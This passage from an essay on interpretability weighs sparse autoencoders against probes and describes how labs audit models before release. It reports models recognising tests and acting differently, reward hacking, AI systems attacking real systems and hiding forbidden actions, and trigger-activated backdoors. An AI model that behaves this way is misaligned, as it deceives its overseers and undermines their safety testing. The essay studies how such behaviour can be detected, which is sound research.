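The probe also takes far less compute. If the training prompts average 200 tokens, running Gemma 2 9B on all of them takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or half a minute on an H100 at 50% efficiency. Training one SAE with 131,072 features for the same layer takes about 3,000 times as much compute.

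Marks doubts that the experiment tests SAEs fairly. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not make a sparse probe generalise better, because a label such as "harmful" need not depend on only a few of the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues accept this as one possible explanation. They also used SAE features to clean the data before training any probes. One of the best features for separating the two collections detected question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. If they had not found this, the linear probe would probably have learned the same accidental pattern.

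Other methods might have found the problem too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods gave results similar to those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when looking for accidental patterns and poor data. It also found that adding SAE probes to ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. The negative result therefore doesn't depend on one dataset, although it concerns questions that already have labelled examples.

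### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

After these results, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in December 2025. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now chose problems that seemed important for the safe development of advanced AI and started with the simplest method that might work.

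One reason was its disappointment with the progress that it and others had made on the ambitious approach. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Meanwhile, those models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating directly, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested.

The team also regretted spending much of 2024 judging its SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would be useful, but nobody knew what people could do with a somewhat smaller error. Testing the SAEs on practical tasks showed more clearly how useful they were.

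In the comments on the post, a researcher objected that demanding a clear route to impact within ten years steers people away from the deepest scientific discoveries, whose uses nobody can predict. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team claims that most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere, but not that work on full understanding should stop.

### Can reuse pay for a dictionary?

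One dictionary can be used for many questions, but each new probe needs its own labelled examples. Suppose preparing each set of examples takes $1,000 of a researcher's time. By the earlier estimate, a 13-million-feature dictionary for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B costs about $90,000 to train, so it would pay for itself after about 90 questions. This assumes the dictionary has a suitable feature for each question and that the feature works as well as a probe, which was not true for harmful intent.

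Labelled examples can also be reused. When a developer trains a new model, the old dictionary becomes obsolete, but researchers can keep the examples and only refit the probe. Dictionaries therefore suit a lab with many questions about one model, while labelled examples are better for a lab that asks the same few questions about every new model. The second situation seems more common in safety testing because developers now release models so often.

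The better argument for dictionaries is that researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs a powerful tool for this kind of exploration, and cites as an example the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. It recommends a purpose-built dataset once researchers have a definite question.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolate it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what it thinks the user believes. The two answers are the same whenever the user is right, and if the user also supplies the labels, they contain the user's mistakes. A probe trained on such data can't distinguish the two mechanisms,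 but an analyst who could read the features involved might be able to.

He and his colleagues tried something similar on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that looked related to gender, without using any data that separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to also work well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that labs would often face the problem if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

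### What developers examined before release

Anthropic has used interpretability in several pre-release assessments without trying to list everything the model represents. For its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it built 100 scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), citing Anthropic's own report on the model (the system card), says that Sonnet misbehaved in none of the scenarios but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test.

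To test whether this suspicion affected the result, the researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent it. They found one by taking the difference between the activations for a statement that a scenario was fictional and those for a statement that it was real. They then subtracted these directions from the model's activations to steer it away from them. With some directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though most settings gave 0–5%. Random directions had no such effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

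Without steering, finding no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%. Steering along a few directions was enough to show that this estimate was unreliable. Google DeepMind points out that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAE features did no better. Even the highest rate with steering was below the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles.

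In 2026, Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 with a method intended to find leads. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of the target model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The method needs no labelled examples or fixed list of features.

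The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The tool is therefore well suited to suggesting what to test, because a false description then wastes some time but does not determine the result of the assessment.

By November 2026, Anthropic was using evidence from interpretability tools to score whole sets of test transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal recognition of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts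 scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices would have differed if the model had not suspected a test. The 43% is a reason to trust the test results less, but it can't be used to correct them. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 did provide such an estimate, although only for scenarios designed to tempt the model.

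### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction to Google DeepMind's. The Anthropic team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, building up from interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two priorities are detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

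Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions also need investigating, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

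Some of this monitoring may need only a probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a high score. Reading a 3,584-number activation with a probe takes about 7,000 FLOPs per token, compared with about 18 billion for running a 9-billion-parameter model. Such a probe can be useful but may not be enough on its own. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers with access to a probe, or control over the model's training, got past it every time.

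### Does the range of inputs set the cost?

testingthewaters argues that the text on which researchers test an explanation matters as much as the explanation's score. The original hope for interpretability was to predict how a model would behave in new situations. An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that cause trouble, and it is of little use if reading the prompt would predict the model's behaviour just as well. The post proposes tests on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, documents such as system prompts that receive special emphasis in training, and jailbreaks.

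The post offers no experiments, but the statistics of testing support its argument. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs on fewer than a fraction $p$ of inputs, researchers need roughly

$$N = \frac{3}{p}$$

random inputs without a single case. For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million inputs. The model's size does not appear in the formula and affects only the price of each check. A model twice as large roughly doubles the compute, while lowering the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies it by 1,000.

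Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much material a safety investigation can cover, although the published description of the search doesn't mention interpretability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real systems. This scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a basic scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that it flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

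At that scale, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take one person 12 years of full-time work. The more inputs a monitor covers, the more accurate it has to be, so even an AUROC of 0.999 may not be good enough.

The harmful-intent experiment, which held the model's size fixed, gives more mixed support. When the probes used rebuilt activations instead of real ones, they lost about 27 times as much performance on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. Extra training on chat data helped the SAEs. Both results suggest that a dictionary must cover the right kinds of text. But the linear probe on real activations hardly got worse on unfamiliar prompts. Interpreting a model over a wider range of inputs need not take much more compute or labour if the model represents a concept in the same way throughout.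 However, some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks resembled those in the training set, and other representations are less stable. Henry gives the example of a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried another dataset.

The range of inputs examined matters most when the purpose is to rule out danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes unknown misalignment that is present everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and warns that the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A larger dictionary alone does not solve this problem. If only a secret phrase triggers a mechanism in the model, and that phrase never appears in the SAE's training text, the dictionary will probably have no feature for that mechanism.

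Inspecting the weights could avoid having to guess the trigger phrase. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained in, including some that only a trigger activates. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the change, so it can't reveal a mechanism that the original already contained.
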